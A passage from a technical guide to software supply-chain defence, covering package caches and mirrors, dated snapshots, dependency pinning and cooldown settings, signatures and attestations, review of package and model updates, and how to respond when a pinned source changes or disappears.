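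Google's Artifact Registry also handles package files and package lists separately. Google Cloud promises that cached items remain available while the public source is offline. But in the forum thread *Artifact Registry errors when pulling already cached images using the PYPI cache*, a user reported occasional "not found" errors for a Python package that had been in the cache for over a week. Google's support staff explained that the cache refreshes its list of Python packages about once an hour, which uses a quota that the user's builds regularly exceeded. It is unclear whether this caused the errors, but the builds still depended on PyPI in a way the user hadn't expected.

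Amazon's CodeArtifact comes closer to a snapshot. Once it has stored a package version, upstream changes normally don't affect that version, according to AWS's *Requesting Maven packages from upstreams and external connections*. For Python, though, AWS says a stored version can gain new files that appear upstream, so projects still need to pin hashes.

Caches also delete things to save space. Harbor gives each new cache a seven-day retention policy by default. The example settings in *Registry as a pull through cache*, the manual for the widely used container registry Distribution, also set a seven-day limit. If a company builds its service once a month, the cache may have deleted the base image by the next build and have to fetch it again. GitLab's cache, however, keeps image data indefinitely unless someone deletes it or turns on an expiry policy, according to *Reduce dependency proxy storage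 for container images*.

A cache also contains only what someone has already requested, so it might lack the translation model in the small company's email service, which loads only when an email arrives in a foreign language. A snapshot should contain the same items next year as today, regardless of who has used them or what has happened at the source.

### Full mirrors

A full mirror includes items nobody has requested yet, but most of its space goes to packages its owner will never use. PyPI reports a total size of 43.6 TB, which would take about four days to download at one gigabit per second. Two packages of nightly TensorFlow builds account for 1.2 TB of that, so excluding a few such projects saves a little space.

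Debian is smaller, at 4,681 GB, and a company can leave out packages for processors it doesn't have. By the figures in Debian's *Mirror Size*, the packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs, the packages that run on any processor and the source code total 1,145 GB.

A full mirror may not keep every package it has today. Debian requires the program that updates an official mirror to delete files that no longer belong there, and the main archive changes four times a day. The normal updates of bandersnatch, a common tool for mirroring PyPI, don't remove packages that were deleted from PyPI, but they do add new versions, so a build that asks for the newest version will still get different results over time.

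A full mirror makes sense for an isolated network whose users can't predict what they will need. Otherwise, copying only the packages in the project's lockfiles is usually better. velodex's *From bandersnatch*, the manual for a rival caching tool, estimates that most mirrors serve a set of packages thousands of times smaller than PyPI. The tool's makers have an interest in saying so, but a team can check by adding up the file sizes in its own lockfiles.

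### Dated snapshots

Debian has kept dated copies of its main archive since 2005, usually taken about six hours apart. A developer who wants the packages as they were on October 4, 2009 puts that date in the address the package manager downloads from.

Debian's snapshot archive saves space by naming each file by its content hash and storing identical files once, as Debian's *Older News* explains. Each snapshot is mainly a list of names and hashes, so adding one takes up space only for new files. The snapshot archive grew by only 37 TB between September 2022 and October 2024, a figure that includes several smaller archives. Saving a complete copy of today's Debian archive every six hours would instead take about 6,800 TB a year (4.681 TB × 4 × 365).

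The hashes are SHA-1, which Debian plans to replace with SHA-256. In 2024, the project set up a new main server with 480 TB of disks for the archive. A company that snapshots only its own dependencies needs far less storage.

Old snapshots conflict with the protection against freeze attacks described earlier. Debian's package lists expire, so the package manager rejects snapshots more than about twelve days old unless the user turns off the expiry check. The safest way to do this is to add `[check-valid-until=no]` only to the snapshot's line in the package sources file. Turning the check off for the whole machine would also let an ordinary mirror hold back security updates.

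Snapshots can have gaps. In September 2019, a package with an extremely long file name broke Debian's import program, and the snapshots for September 4 to 8 are lost. When no snapshot exists for the requested time, the archive delivers the last one before it, so a user who asks for September 6 will probably get older packages without an error. A snapshot service should alert its operators when an import fails.

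### Making a snapshot

Suppose the small company wants its own copy of everything the email service needs. It sets aside one machine for imports, the only one that may download from public sources. For the Python packages, the import machine runs:

```
python -m pip download --require-hashes --only-binary :all: \
    -r requirements.txt -d packages
```

The import machine should have the same operating system, processor type and Python version as the servers, because pip otherwise picks the wrong files. For the classifier, the command is:

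```
hf download example/classifier --revision MODEL_COMMIT \
    --local-dir classifier
```

For container images, an ordinary pull and push may copy only the version for one type of processor, and the digest in the Dockerfile then won't match. The tool skopeo can copy all the versions and keep the digest:

```
skopeo copy --all --preserve-digests \
    docker://SOURCE_IMAGE@sha256:DIGEST \
    docker://PRIVATE_REGISTRY/python:2026-12-05
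```

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Fetch each item by its recorded hash. The model's weights need the separate SHA-256 check, since the download command may not do it.
2. Scan the files that arrived, not the source code on the project's web page, which may be different. A malware scanner can't judge a model's weights, so run the labeled test emails through the classifier too.
3. Record where each item came from, its commit or version, its hash, its licence, the date, and the person responsible for it. Save the text of the licence as well, because the owner may later change or delete it.
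4. Store the files where build machines and servers can read them but only the import machine can write. Give each snapshot a date and never add to it afterwards.
5. Block build machines and servers from public registries and hubs. Otherwise, a reference that everyone has overlooked will go on working, and nobody will learn that the snapshot is incomplete.
6. Empty the local caches, then build and start the service with only the private store in reach.

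For the rehearsal, pip needs to know that it should ignore PyPI:

```
python -m pip install --no-index --find-links packages \
    --require-hashes -r requirements.txt
```

Hugging Face's library has a similar setting, `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1`, but a firewall is a better test because it also blocks programs that don't support the setting. The rehearsal should cover every feature, including email translation.

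Some of the company's references don't fit this scheme easily. GitHub's own build machines need internet access, so the company would have to run the build on its own hardware to do steps 5 and 6 properly. The nightly list of blocked senders is useful only if it is recent, so the import machine can fetch it each night, reject a list that is empty or much longer than the last, and keep the previous night's copy in case the download fails.

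The private store is also a target for attackers, as the July 2026 breach of an Artifactory proxy showed, so the recorded hashes should be kept on a separate machine.

### How much space models need

Model weights usually take up most of a snapshot. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each needs 140 GB. Storing three revisions of twenty such models takes 20 × 3 × 140 GB, or 8.4 TB.

That assumes every revision has different weights. A new revision often changes only the description or the tokenizer, and a store that keeps a single copy of identical files then needs hardly any extra space. The middle row of the table below assumes that six of the twenty models (30%) changed their weights once. That is close to the 28% of base models that Chen and colleagues found were updated within 17 weeks, although some of those updates may not have changed the weights.

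| Change between revisions | Sets of weights | Space | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights every time | 60 | 8.4 TB | $193 |
| Six models changed their weights once | 26 | 3.6 TB | $84 |
| No new weights | 20 | 2.8 TB | $64 |

The costs assume a rate of $0.023 per gigabyte per month, for many years Amazon's list price for standard S3 storage in Virginia. Prices change and vary by region, so a real budget should use the provider's current rate. A second copy doubles the storage cost, and cloud providers usually charge extra when data leaves their network.

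If further training changes all of a model's weights, even slightly, every weight file gets a new hash, so storing identical files only once saves no space. Some repositories contain the same weights in two formats, and downloading only the one the service loads can halve the space needed.

Even the largest figure in the table is modest for a company that runs models of this size. Restore time may matter more. At one gigabit per second, one model takes about 19 minutes to copy and all 8.4 TB take about 19 hours, so the models that customers depend on should be restored first.

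### The malicious module in Go's mirror

A permanent copy also preserves bad content. In November 2021, someone published a Go module called `boltdb-go/bolt`, imitating the name of the popular database module BoltDB. When a program opened a database, a backdoor in the module connected to the attacker's server and ran any commands it received.

After Go's module mirror had stored version 1.3.1 of a backdoored imitation of BoltDB, the attacker moved that version's tag on GitHub to clean code. Anyone who inspected the repository saw nothing wrong, but the go command still downloaded the backdoored version from the mirror. Boychenko (2025), in *Go Supply Chain Attack*, reported the module on February 4, 2025, more than three years later. He counted 8,367 packages that depend on the genuine BoltDB but did not say how many developers had installed the imitation by choosing the wrong name.

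Go's checksum database did not protect people who used the mirror, because it had recorded the hash of the backdoored code. It would probably have alerted anyone who bypassed the mirror, since under Go's normal rules the clean code from GitHub would have failed the check with a security error. But because the error would have appeared on the harmless copy, a developer in a hurry might have "fixed" it by going back to the mirror.

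Boychenko still considers it a net benefit that the mirror's copies can't change, and his reasoning is sound. If the mirror had followed the tag, users would have received this attacker's cleanup, but they would also have received a thief's replacement of good code in any other module. He points out that this protection can't be turned off, but Google can still remove a module from the mirror, and his company, Socket, asked it to. A Google spokesperson told TechRadar that the module was removed within days of the report, and Go (2025) lists the module in a public database of vulnerabilities.

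Well before this, the mirror had drawn criticism for keeping withdrawn code. DeVault (2021), in *proxy.golang.org allows many Go packages to be silently broken*, pointed out that an author who removes a version probably has a good reason. The Go team advises such authors to publish a new version that marks the bad one as "retracted", which hides it from the go command without breaking existing builds. Retraction works well for honest mistakes, but an attacker has no reason to retract anything.

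Google's removal also didn't reach private copies, so a company that had saved the module in its own store would have gone on using it. *Enhance bandersnatch mirror to optionally delete packages detected as no longer found* describes a similar case on a private PyPI mirror. The mirror copied a package called tohoku-tus-iot-automation on March 6. By the next day, PyPI had removed the package as malicious, and the mirror's log showed that it was gone from PyPI. The mirror still kept its copy until March 18, when the operators found it while investigating a problem and deleted it by hand.

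A snapshot's owner should check its contents every day against public lists of malicious packages and vulnerabilities. When an item disappears from the source, someone should find out why. Deleting it from the snapshot automatically would defeat the snapshot's purpose, since such a rule would have removed left-pad as readily as malware. Blocking new installs of the item until someone has investigated is reasonable if those installs can wait a few hours.

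### Old holes, licences and deletion duties

A snapshot from June keeps all the security holes its packages had in June. Debian publishes security fixes in a separate archive with its own dated snapshots, so a developer who moves the main archive's date forward but forgets the security archive's date will get newer packages without the latest fixes. Old snapshots are worth rescanning even though their files haven't changed, because people keep finding holes in old code.

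Many models have no stated licence, which in most countries means the author has given no general permission to copy them. A company that can't get permission from the owner should look for another model before its product depends on the unlicensed one.

A licence may also allow a company to use an item but not to pass it on, so a copy that is fine on an internal server could break the licence in a public repository. Shared caches can accidentally cause a similar problem, because if an administrator gives Harbor a login for a private source, everyone with access to the cache can download anything that login gives access to. The Distribution manual gives the same warning. A model that each user may download only after accepting its conditions should therefore go in a part of the store with restricted access.

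Some content must be deleted, such as the illegal links in private copies of LAION-5B. Privacy law can also require a company to delete personal data from a dataset. The deletion has to cover every snapshot that contains the affected file, the backups, and any servers that have loaded it. Storing files by hash makes this easier, since one search finds every snapshot that contains the file. Recording the hash and the reason for the deletion prevents a colleague from importing the file again.

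Some storage services offer a lock that even the account's owner can't lift before a set date. This stops an attacker from destroying a snapshot, but it could also stop a company from deleting data when the law requires it. For datasets that might contain personal data, a lock that two named people can lift together is a better choice.

Without a lock, a mistake can delete everything. Deleting a CodeArtifact repository is permanent, and the guide *Protecting AWS CodeArtifact Repositories from Accidental Deletion* warns that builds that depend on it fail immediately. A second copy should be in a separate account, so that one wrong command or stolen password can't remove both.

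### Public archives as a fallback

When a company has no copy of its own, a public archive may have one. Software Heritage, started by the French research institute Inria, collects source code from GitHub and many other places. It identifies files and folders by hashes of their content, so a developer who knows the right hash can check that the retrieved copy matches. It is a good place to look for the source of a deleted library. It is much less useful for replacing a compiled package, because a fresh build from the source may not match the hash in the lockfile. It also isn't a general archive of model weights.

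Most of the code on PyPI is also available as a set of GitHub repositories. *You can now download PyPI locally* gives the collection's size as under 370 GB, less than 1% of what PyPI takes up. Git compresses code very well, but the collection presumably contains the unpacked files, not the original archives. A developer could use it to read or repair a lost package, but pip couldn't check the result against the old hash.

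StableBuild, a service that keeps dated copies of PyPI, offers an index of deleted packages. Its developer acknowledged in the forum thread *An index for deleted PyPI packages / versions* that it is difficult to keep old versions available without exposing users to malware, since registries delete both. The index now shows a warning for packages on a public list of known malware, but not for malware that nobody has reported yet.

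The operators of these archives don't guarantee that any company's packages will be there, and an archive may lack the version a company needs. It helps to check in advance whether an archive has a few important dependencies. A file from an archive should go through the same import steps as any other download, and the recorded hash matters even more here because the original publisher may no longer be around to ask.

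## Deciding when to accept an update

Pins and snapshots block fixes as well as attacks. Installing every update immediately may bring in a malicious release before anyone has noticed it, but waiting leaves open the security holes that the update fixes, and attackers can often learn about a hole from the announcement of its fix.

Updating less often reduces the risk of installing a malicious release but delays security fixes. A project that took the newest LiteLLM release once a day had about an 11% chance of getting a malicious one. A project that updated once a month, at a random time, had about a 0.35% chance (2.53 hours of exposure out of 720), but it waits 15 days on average for every security fix. He and colleagues note that many published vulnerabilities are hard to exploit, whereas malicious code can do its damage immediately. A few days' delay is therefore worthwhile for most routine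 updates, as long as urgent fixes can skip it.

### What pinning direct dependencies achieves

Security guides often tell developers to pin dependencies, which means replacing version ranges with exact versions. The Scorecard project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, includes pinning among its 18 recommended practices. In a study of npm, He and colleagues tested the effect of pinning only a project's direct dependencies.

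One study took 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub repositories and made a second version of each project's dependency file, replacing each version range with the lowest version it allowed. Because npm can select package versions as of an earlier date, the study could compute the full set of dependencies for both files at five dates between September 2022 and September 2023. It then counted the floating requirements in each set, which are dependencies specified by a range instead of an exact version. Each of these could let in a new malicious release.

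On average, pinning reduced the count only from 432 to 428. The median GitHub repository had 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones, and a project's own pins don't change the dependency versions those 150 packages require. Pinning also raised the average number of dependencies with known vulnerabilities from 2.13 to 2.70, because nobody in the simulation updated the pins.

The effect depended on the size of the project. In the statistical model that He and colleagues fitted, pinning changes the logarithm of the number of floating requirements (plus one) by

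−0.519 + 0.084 × ln(*n*)

where *n* is the total number of packages. For a project with 50 packages this comes to −0.19, or about 17% fewer floating requirements. For one with 1,000 packages it is +0.06, or about 6% more. Pinning stops helping and starts to do harm at 498 packages (482 with the rounded numbers above), and 26% of the GitHub repositories were at least that large.

Pinning can backfire because of how npm handles conflicts. Suppose an application requires `parser ^1.2.0` and another of its dependencies, `forms`, requires `parser ^1.4.0`. npm can install one copy of `parser`, say 1.5.0, for both. If the developer pins `parser` to 1.2.0, `forms` can't use that copy, so npm installs 1.2.0 for the application and 1.5.0 for `forms`. Each copy has its own dependencies, mostly specified as version ranges, and the older copy may need packages that the newer one has dropped. In a large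 project, these extra version ranges can outnumber the ones that the pins removed.

Most other package managers install only one version of each package. Hao He and colleagues expect pinning to have little benefit there either. They don't expect it to backfire, but developers would have to resolve more version conflicts by hand.

The simulation probably makes pinning look somewhat worse than it is. It pins packages to the lowest version allowed, but a developer pinning a package today would normally choose the current version, which should cause fewer conflicts. It also counts two floating requirements for the same package separately, even if a single hijacked release would satisfy both, so 6% more floating requirements doesn't mean 6% more risk. Still, a dozen pins seem unlikely to do much about hundreds of packages that other people's version ranges select.

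These results don't apply to a complete lockfile with hashes. In the simulation, npm chose the transitive dependencies again at each date, whereas an install from a lockfile uses the versions already recorded, so the ranges don't matter. He et al. recommend that applications keep a lockfile in their repository, which 44% of the GitHub repositories did.

### Pinning by a hundred maintainers

He and colleagues also asked whether a few maintainers could protect everyone else. They mapped 1.57 million npm packages and the 7.87 million dependencies between them, then simulated attacks on the 1,000 packages whose compromise would affect the most downloads. With no defence, the average attack reached 1.93% of all npm downloads.

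| Packages whose maintainers pin and review | Pins on direct dependencies only | Pins passed on to users |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% less spread | 51% less |
| 100 | 30% less | 76% less |

With 100 packages, the average attack would reach about 1.35% of downloads under npm's current rules, but only about 0.47% if packages could publish their lockfiles and npm respected them.

These figures describe a best case in which the chosen maintainers review every update immediately and recognize all malware, which no real team can do. They could still help a foundation or a large company decide where to spend money on security, since paying for reviews of updates to 100 packages is much more realistic than changing the habits of every npm developer.

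### Cooldowns and their settings

A cooldown makes a package manager ignore releases younger than a set age. It helps when the package manager is choosing new versions, which is when a lockfile can't help. The settings below come from npm's documentation, pnpm's *Dependency Resolution Settings* (pnpm is another installer for npm packages), Stéphane's announcement of pip 26.1, and Astral, the company that makes uv.

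| Tool | Setting for a seven-day delay | Delay if nobody sets one |
|---|---|---|
| npm, from 11.10 | `min-release-age=7` in `.npmrc` | None |
| pnpm, from 10.16 | `minimumReleaseAge: 10080` in `pnpm-workspace.yaml` | One day, since version 11 |
| pip, from 26.1 | `uploaded-prior-to = P7D` under `[install]` in `pip.conf` | None |
| uv, from 0.9.17 | `exclude-newer = "7 days"` under `[tool.uv]` in `pyproject.toml` | None |

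npm's delay setting is in days and pnpm's is in minutes, so copying a value of 7 from npm's configuration file into pnpm's gives a delay of seven minutes instead of seven days.

pnpm's built-in delay is also weaker than it looks. If every version that fits the requested range is less than a day old, pnpm installs one of them anyway. It refuses only if the project sets `minimumReleaseAge` explicitly, so it's worth writing the setting down even for a one-day delay.

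Some private mirrors don't pass on publication dates. By default, pnpm then skips the cooldown check for the affected package, while uv treats the file as unavailable. A team that installs through its own mirror should test the cooldown by requesting a release it knows is too new. uv measures the age of each file rather than of the version, so it also delays a new file added to an old release.

Many teams let a bot such as Dependabot or Renovate propose updates. These bots have their own cooldowns, and *package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that Dependabot now waits three days by default. Renovate's *minimum release age* recommends setting a delay in the package manager too. The bot may wait a week before proposing a new version of one package, but when the package manager updates the lockfile, it may pick transitive dependencies released an hour ago.

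A cooldown can also count from the wrong date. For GitHub Actions, Nesbitt found that Dependabot uses the date of the commit behind a tag, so a release published yesterday passes a seven-day check if its commit is 100 days old. Rust and Go users have less protection still, because Cargo's cooldown works only in Rust's experimental nightly builds and Go's is still a proposal.

Few projects had turned on Dependabot's cooldown before it became the default. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot and found that 135 of them, about 9%, adopted the cooldown between July 2025 and April 2026. Of the configurations with a general delay, 64.3% used seven days. That may be due more to security scanners than to projects' own calculations. Scanner warnings prompted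 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, and one scanner, zizmor, warns about any delay shorter than seven days. One repository in the study tried to set a cooldown but got no delay, because it had written `default: 4` where Dependabot expects `default-days: 4`.

### One day or seven

| Malicious release | Time until someone removed, blocked or found it | One-day delay | Seven-day delay |
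|---|---|---|---|
| debug, chalk and 16 other npm packages, 2025 | About 2.5 hours | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| telnyx, 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Shai-Hulud 2.0, an npm worm, 2025 | About 12 hours | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| flatmap-stream, inside event-stream, 2018 | More than six weeks | Fails | Fails |
| The BoltDB imitation for Go, 2021 | More than three years | Fails | Fails |

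The times for the two npm attacks of 2025 come from Sobol's *How We're Protecting Our Newsroom from npm Supply Chain Attacks*, which describes a trial at the Seattle Times.

In these cases, a one-day delay works as well as a seven-day delay, but seven days leaves more margin. A one-day delay would have outlasted Shai-Hulud 2.0 by only half a day, and an attack on a holiday weekend could easily last the full day. Nesbitt cites the engineer William Woodruff's review of ten supply chain attacks. Eight lasted less than a week, so a seven-day delay would have avoided them. The sample is small and hand-picked, though, and it leaves out any attacks that nobody has discovered.

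He et al. cite a 2020 finding that malicious packages stayed available for 209 days on average, while according to pnpm's documentation, most are removed within an hour. Both could be right, because a few packages that survive for years can raise an average considerably, and malware in an obscure package attracts less attention than malware in LiteLLM. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes attackers who had been publishing since August 2023 and had released eight malicious packages, and no practical cooldown protects against a campaign like that.

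Waiting seven days seems a sensible default for routine updates. Waiting thirty would not have avoided either of the long-lived attacks in the table, and it would leave ordinary bugs unfixed for three more weeks.

### Would anyone find the malware if everyone waited?

A common objection to cooldowns is that they only work because other people install new releases first and are harmed by the malicious ones. If everyone waited a week, the argument goes, people would discover the malware on the eighth day instead of the first.

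Past attacks partly support this objection. An engineer at FutureSearch found the LiteLLM malware because it froze his laptop, and PyPI received 13 user reports about the malicious releases. A developer uncovered the event-stream attack while looking into an odd warning. With a cooldown, neither the engineer nor the developer would have been running the bad release so early.

Security companies find many other attacks by downloading and examining new releases. Koi Security found the change in postmark-mcp, and Socket found the BoltDB imitation. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* credits Aikido's researchers with uncovering the worm of August 2026. PyPI also works with outside researchers who regularly scan its packages, and reports from trusted researchers triggered the quarantine of telnyx. The first report on telnyx came 1 hour 45 minutes after upload, only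 26 minutes longer than the first report on LiteLLM took. Researchers were probably already watching for that attacker, so other attacks may take longer to find, but a seven-day wait allows much more time than the two hours needed here.

Scanners can detect malicious code before it has run or harmed anyone, so they may catch malware during the cooldown even if an attacker programs it to wait eight days. They will do worse with code like flatmap-stream's, which was encrypted and did nothing outside one Bitcoin app. Some people will also keep installing new releases immediately, because they need a fix or have never heard of cooldowns.

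If cooldowns become nearly universal, registries could make the waiting period more useful by letting researchers examine a release before anyone else can install it. Similar delays already exist. Debian keeps new packages in its "unstable" collection for 2 to 10 days before moving them to "testing", and gem.coop, a community server for Ruby packages, offers an address where new releases appear after 48 hours.

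### A rule for urgent fixes

A reasonable rule is to install a release early only if it meets both of these conditions:

- A security advisory, found somewhere other than in the release itself, names that exact version as the fix.
- An outsider could use the flaw against this particular system, or attackers are already using it elsewhere and nobody has had time to check.

The first condition is needed because an attacker can label a malicious release "urgent security fix". The second keeps exceptions rare, since many flaws are in features a given project never uses.

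The exception should cover only one version. Sobol gives the example of a critical vulnerability in React, a library for building web pages, that became public in December 2025. With pnpm, a team can exempt the fixed version by number and leave every other check on. React normally has no install scripts, so if the fixed version had contained one, pnpm would have blocked it and the team would have had good reason for suspicion.

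npm's exemption list works by package name, so an exempted package can always go straight to its newest release. The team should remove the name as soon as the lockfile contains the fix. uv can set a separate cutoff date for one package, which lets in the fix but not whatever comes after it:

```toml
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "7 days"
exclude-newer-package = { webkit-example = "2026-12-05T12:00:00Z" }
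```

With pip, adding `--uploaded-prior-to=P0D` to a command turns off the delay for everything that command installs, so unpinned transitive dependencies lose that protection too.

Dependabot and Renovate skip their cooldowns for security updates by default, but a package manager may not. If the only fixed version is too new for the cooldown, `npm audit fix` keeps the vulnerable one, prints a warning and exits with an error code. A script that ignores the error will leave the vulnerability in place, so somebody should receive these warnings.

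### What signatures and attestations add

A signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved these exact bytes. An attestation is a signed statement about where and how someone built or published a file, such as the repository and workflow it came from. Trusted publishing lets a chosen build workflow upload releases with a short-lived token.

All of these give evidence about who published a file, but not that the publisher meant well or controlled the account. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten malicious versions of one npm package, all with valid attestations. The keyv attacker had done the same earlier that month. A well-known name or verified status is no guarantee either. Mascellino's *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets* (2026) reports that in June 2026 attackers put backdoors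 in 32 packages under Red Hat's official npm namespace. Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* mentions a VS Code extension that carried a backdoor for 18 minutes under a verified publisher.

Attestations are most useful as a warning when a new release lacks one that earlier releases had. In the "s1ngularity" incident of August 2025, attackers published malicious npm packages from their own machines, without the attestations that earlier releases had. pnpm can refuse such releases with the setting `trustPolicy: no-downgrade`, which is off by default. It ranks trusted publishing highest, then an ordinary attestation, then no attestation, and blocks any version that ranks lower than an earlier one. This will sometimes block a legitimate release, such as when a maintainer publishes an emergency fix by hand because the build system is down. The setting also can't help with a project that never had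 attestations. LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing only after its attack, so a similar check would probably not have flagged the releases published with a stolen token.

OpenSSF's model-signing tool hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes. A user who knows which signer to expect can detect a changed, missing or added file, even if the model came from an unfamiliar mirror. The signature covers the weights and the tokenizer together, so it would have kept the small company with the email service from pinning one and forgetting the other. The signature gives no information about how the model behaves or what its training data contained.

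Current figures for the share of packages or models with attestations are hard to find. PyPI's guidance recommends attestations to maintainers but gives no figure. A registry-wide share would be of limited use anyway, because a project depends on only a few hundred particular packages. For an npm project, `npm audit signatures --json --include-attestations` lists the attestations of its installed packages, so a team can calculate its own share. For most models, it's safest to assume there is no signature and rely on a recorded hash.

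### Reviewing a package update

Nobody can read every changed line when a project updates hundreds of packages, so the routine below focuses review on the kinds of changes that past attackers have made.

1. **Collect the updates.** Let a bot propose routine updates once a week or once a month, with the cooldown set in both the bot and the package manager. Handle urgent fixes separately, so that a reviewer can see exactly what each one changes.
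2. **Look for new names in the lockfile.** For each new package, such as flatmap-stream in the event-stream attack, find out which dependency asked for it, who publishes it and how long it has existed. Also check for any download address that has moved to a different host.
3. **Compare the publisher with last time.** A new owner or a missing attestation calls for an explanation from the project, preferably somewhere other than the package's own page.
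4. **Check the install scripts.** In npm 12, `npm approve-scripts --allow-scripts-pending` helps a team review the scripts waiting for approval, and GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) advises saving the resulting list with the project. Sobol's team found three packages with scripts in its first project and needed none of them. It expects each later review to take about 15 minutes.
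5. **Read the changes in the riskiest packages.** These are the ones that steps 2 to 4 flagged, and any that handle passwords or payments. Compare the published archives, for example with `npm diff`, not the source repositories.
6. **Build and test without secrets.** The test machine shouldn't hold publishing tokens or customers' data, because malware can run during installation. Passing the tests, as the infected keyv release would have done, shows only that the software still works.
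7. **Save the result.** Commit the new lockfile, add the files to a new snapshot and keep the old snapshot, so that going back takes minutes.

A team that has time for only part of this should keep the cooldown, the check for new names and the machine without secrets. All three take little effort, and the machine without secrets limits the damage even if the other two fail.

### Reviewing a model update

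Old packages accumulate known security holes, which their publishers fix in new releases. Model weights don't usually get such fixes, and the program that loads them is a package with its own updates. So a service can normally keep using the current revision of a working model until a new revision offers something the service needs.

When there is a reason to update, the first step is to compare the files in the pinned commit with those in the new one. If only the description has changed, there's no need to test anything or move the pin. A change to the weights, tokenizer, configuration or the model's own code can alter the model's answers, so it needs testing, and a person also needs to read any new code.

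Waiting helps less with models than with packages. It gives an owner time to notice a stolen account, but a week on the hub doesn't mean anyone has tested how the new weights behave. If a team wants a delay, it should start on the day the team's own check first detected the commit. The date inside a Git commit comes from the computer that made it, so an attacker can backdate it.

The next step is to run both revisions on the same labeled examples and compare the answers one by one. Suppose the small company has 1,000 labeled emails. The old classifier puts 940 in the correct folder and the new one 945. The new model corrects 40 of the old one's errors but makes 35 new ones. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 9 (√75) between those numbers, so a gap of 5 is no evidence that the new model is better. But at least 75 of every 1,000 emails would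 now go to a different folder, and the staff who rely on those folders would notice.

Someone should read those 75 emails, because the mistakes may not be equally serious. A few lost complaints about a dangerous product could do far more harm than 35 newsletters in the wrong folder. The company should decide beforehand which mistakes would rule out the update, whatever the overall score.

After that, the company can run the new model alongside the old one on real mail for a week, using only the old model's answers. This reveals problems that the labeled set is too old or too small to contain. If it then switches, it should log which commit sorted each email and keep the old weights ready.

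These tests can't rule out a hidden trigger phrase, so the company also needs to know who published the weights and have a good reason to trust that publisher. An update from a new owner deserves more suspicion than its test results alone would justify.

The same tests are worth running after some package updates. A new version of Transformers may split text differently or use different defaults, which can change the answers even though the model's hash is the same.

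## Responding when a source has changed or vanished

When a pinned system stops building, the cause may be an attack, an author's mistake or a network fault, and all three can produce the same error.

### What the first signs may mean

| Sign | Possible attack | Possible harmless cause | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash mismatch | Someone replaced the file | A damaged cache or a repacked archive | Clear the cache, download again, and compare the contents with a saved copy |
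| 404 or 403 | The registry blocked a malicious item | The owner deleted, renamed or hid it | The registry's notices and the project's announcements |
| 502 or 503 | Unlikely | An outage | Try later, or from another network |
| Redirect to another owner | A stranger may be able to claim the old name | The project moved | Whether the original publisher announced the move |
| New owner | Someone took over the name or account | An agreed handover | A statement from the old owner |
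| Tag points to a new commit | Someone moved it to malicious code | Tags such as `v5` move with each release | The commit's signature and the commit before it |

On January 30, 2023, hash checks failed in many projects at once because GitHub had changed how it compressed source code downloads. GitHub's *Update on the future stability of source code archives and hashes* (2023) explains that the files inside the archives were identical. Anyone who unpacked an old and a new archive could have confirmed this. GitHub reversed the change and promised six months' notice of any future one.

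Hash checks on old PyPI releases used to produce false alarms. If a maintainer added a prebuilt file to an old release, older versions of pip could choose that file and then reject it because its hash wasn't on the user's list. A database query in the forum thread *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI* found that, in about a year, 1,295 projects had added files at least 14 days after a release. PyPI now rejects files added that late, so a new hash mismatch on an old release is more suspicious than before.

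Downloads can also fail because of ordinary technical faults. For about two weeks in August 2026, some PyPI users got 502 and 503 errors, many of them caused by a single faulty cache server. A 403 error can have a more serious cause. StepSecurity reports that, hours after a malicious commit, GitHub's automated abuse detection disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within 105 seconds, and all of them then returned 403.

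A moved tag is the hardest sign to notice. The Trivy attacker copied each original commit's author, dates and message onto the malicious one. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the forgeries could be detected because they lacked GitHub's signature and because commits dated as early as 2021 came after one dated March 2026. GitHub's website showed an "Immutable" label beside the malicious tags, so that label doesn't prove a tag still points to its original commit. BoostSecurity Labs reports that GitHub's public event archive doesn't record such moves, but a team can keep its own record by saving the output of `git ls-remote --tags REPOSITORY` every day and comparing it with the previous day's.

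### Refreshing the hash

The usual mistake is to replace the recorded hash with the new one so that the build passes. Some error messages encourage this. When a hash doesn't match, pip's message starts with advice to update the hashes if the user has changed package versions, and the warning about tampering comes after that. In the forum thread *Error*, the mismatch was intermittent in automated builds, and a participant wondered whether PyPI was briefly unreachable. The right response to a temporary fault like that is to retry with the old hash.

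A user complained on Go's issue tracker that Go's security error didn't explain how to find the cause. In the mailing-list thread *go.sum security error* (2021), a module's author had apparently moved the tag for version 1.1.1 to different code. One reply suggested a setting that turns off the check, but called it insecure. Another pointed out that the error was correct and that the user's own cache might contain the wrong copy. If so, deleting the cache would solve the problem without turning off the check.

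Nobody should change a recorded hash until someone has unpacked the old and new files on a machine without secrets, read the differences, and found the publisher's explanation for the change somewhere other than the download page. If no old copy exists, it's safer to treat the item as replaced.

### When a source withdraws an item

1. Protect the copies that still work. Pause automatic cache clean-up and put off restarts, because a running server may hold the company's last copy.
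2. Restore the item from a snapshot onto a test machine and check it against the recorded hash.
3. Before customers depend on the restored copy, find out why the item disappeared and whether its licence allows continued use. If the reason is malware, or nobody can find a reason, follow the procedure for a replaced item. If the law requires deletion, delete the copy too.
4. Point the service at the private copy, and name someone to watch for security holes, since the publisher may no longer fix them.
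5. Choose a replacement and test it as carefully as an update from an unknown publisher. It might be a maintained fork, another model or a few lines of the company's own code.

The third step matters because a source may have been withdrawn in response to an attack. Trivy's maintainers deleted all seven hijacked tags of setup-trivy and restored only v0.2.6. A team whose workflow uses v0.2.3 now gets an error, which may be the team's first sign that the workflow ran malicious code days or months earlier.

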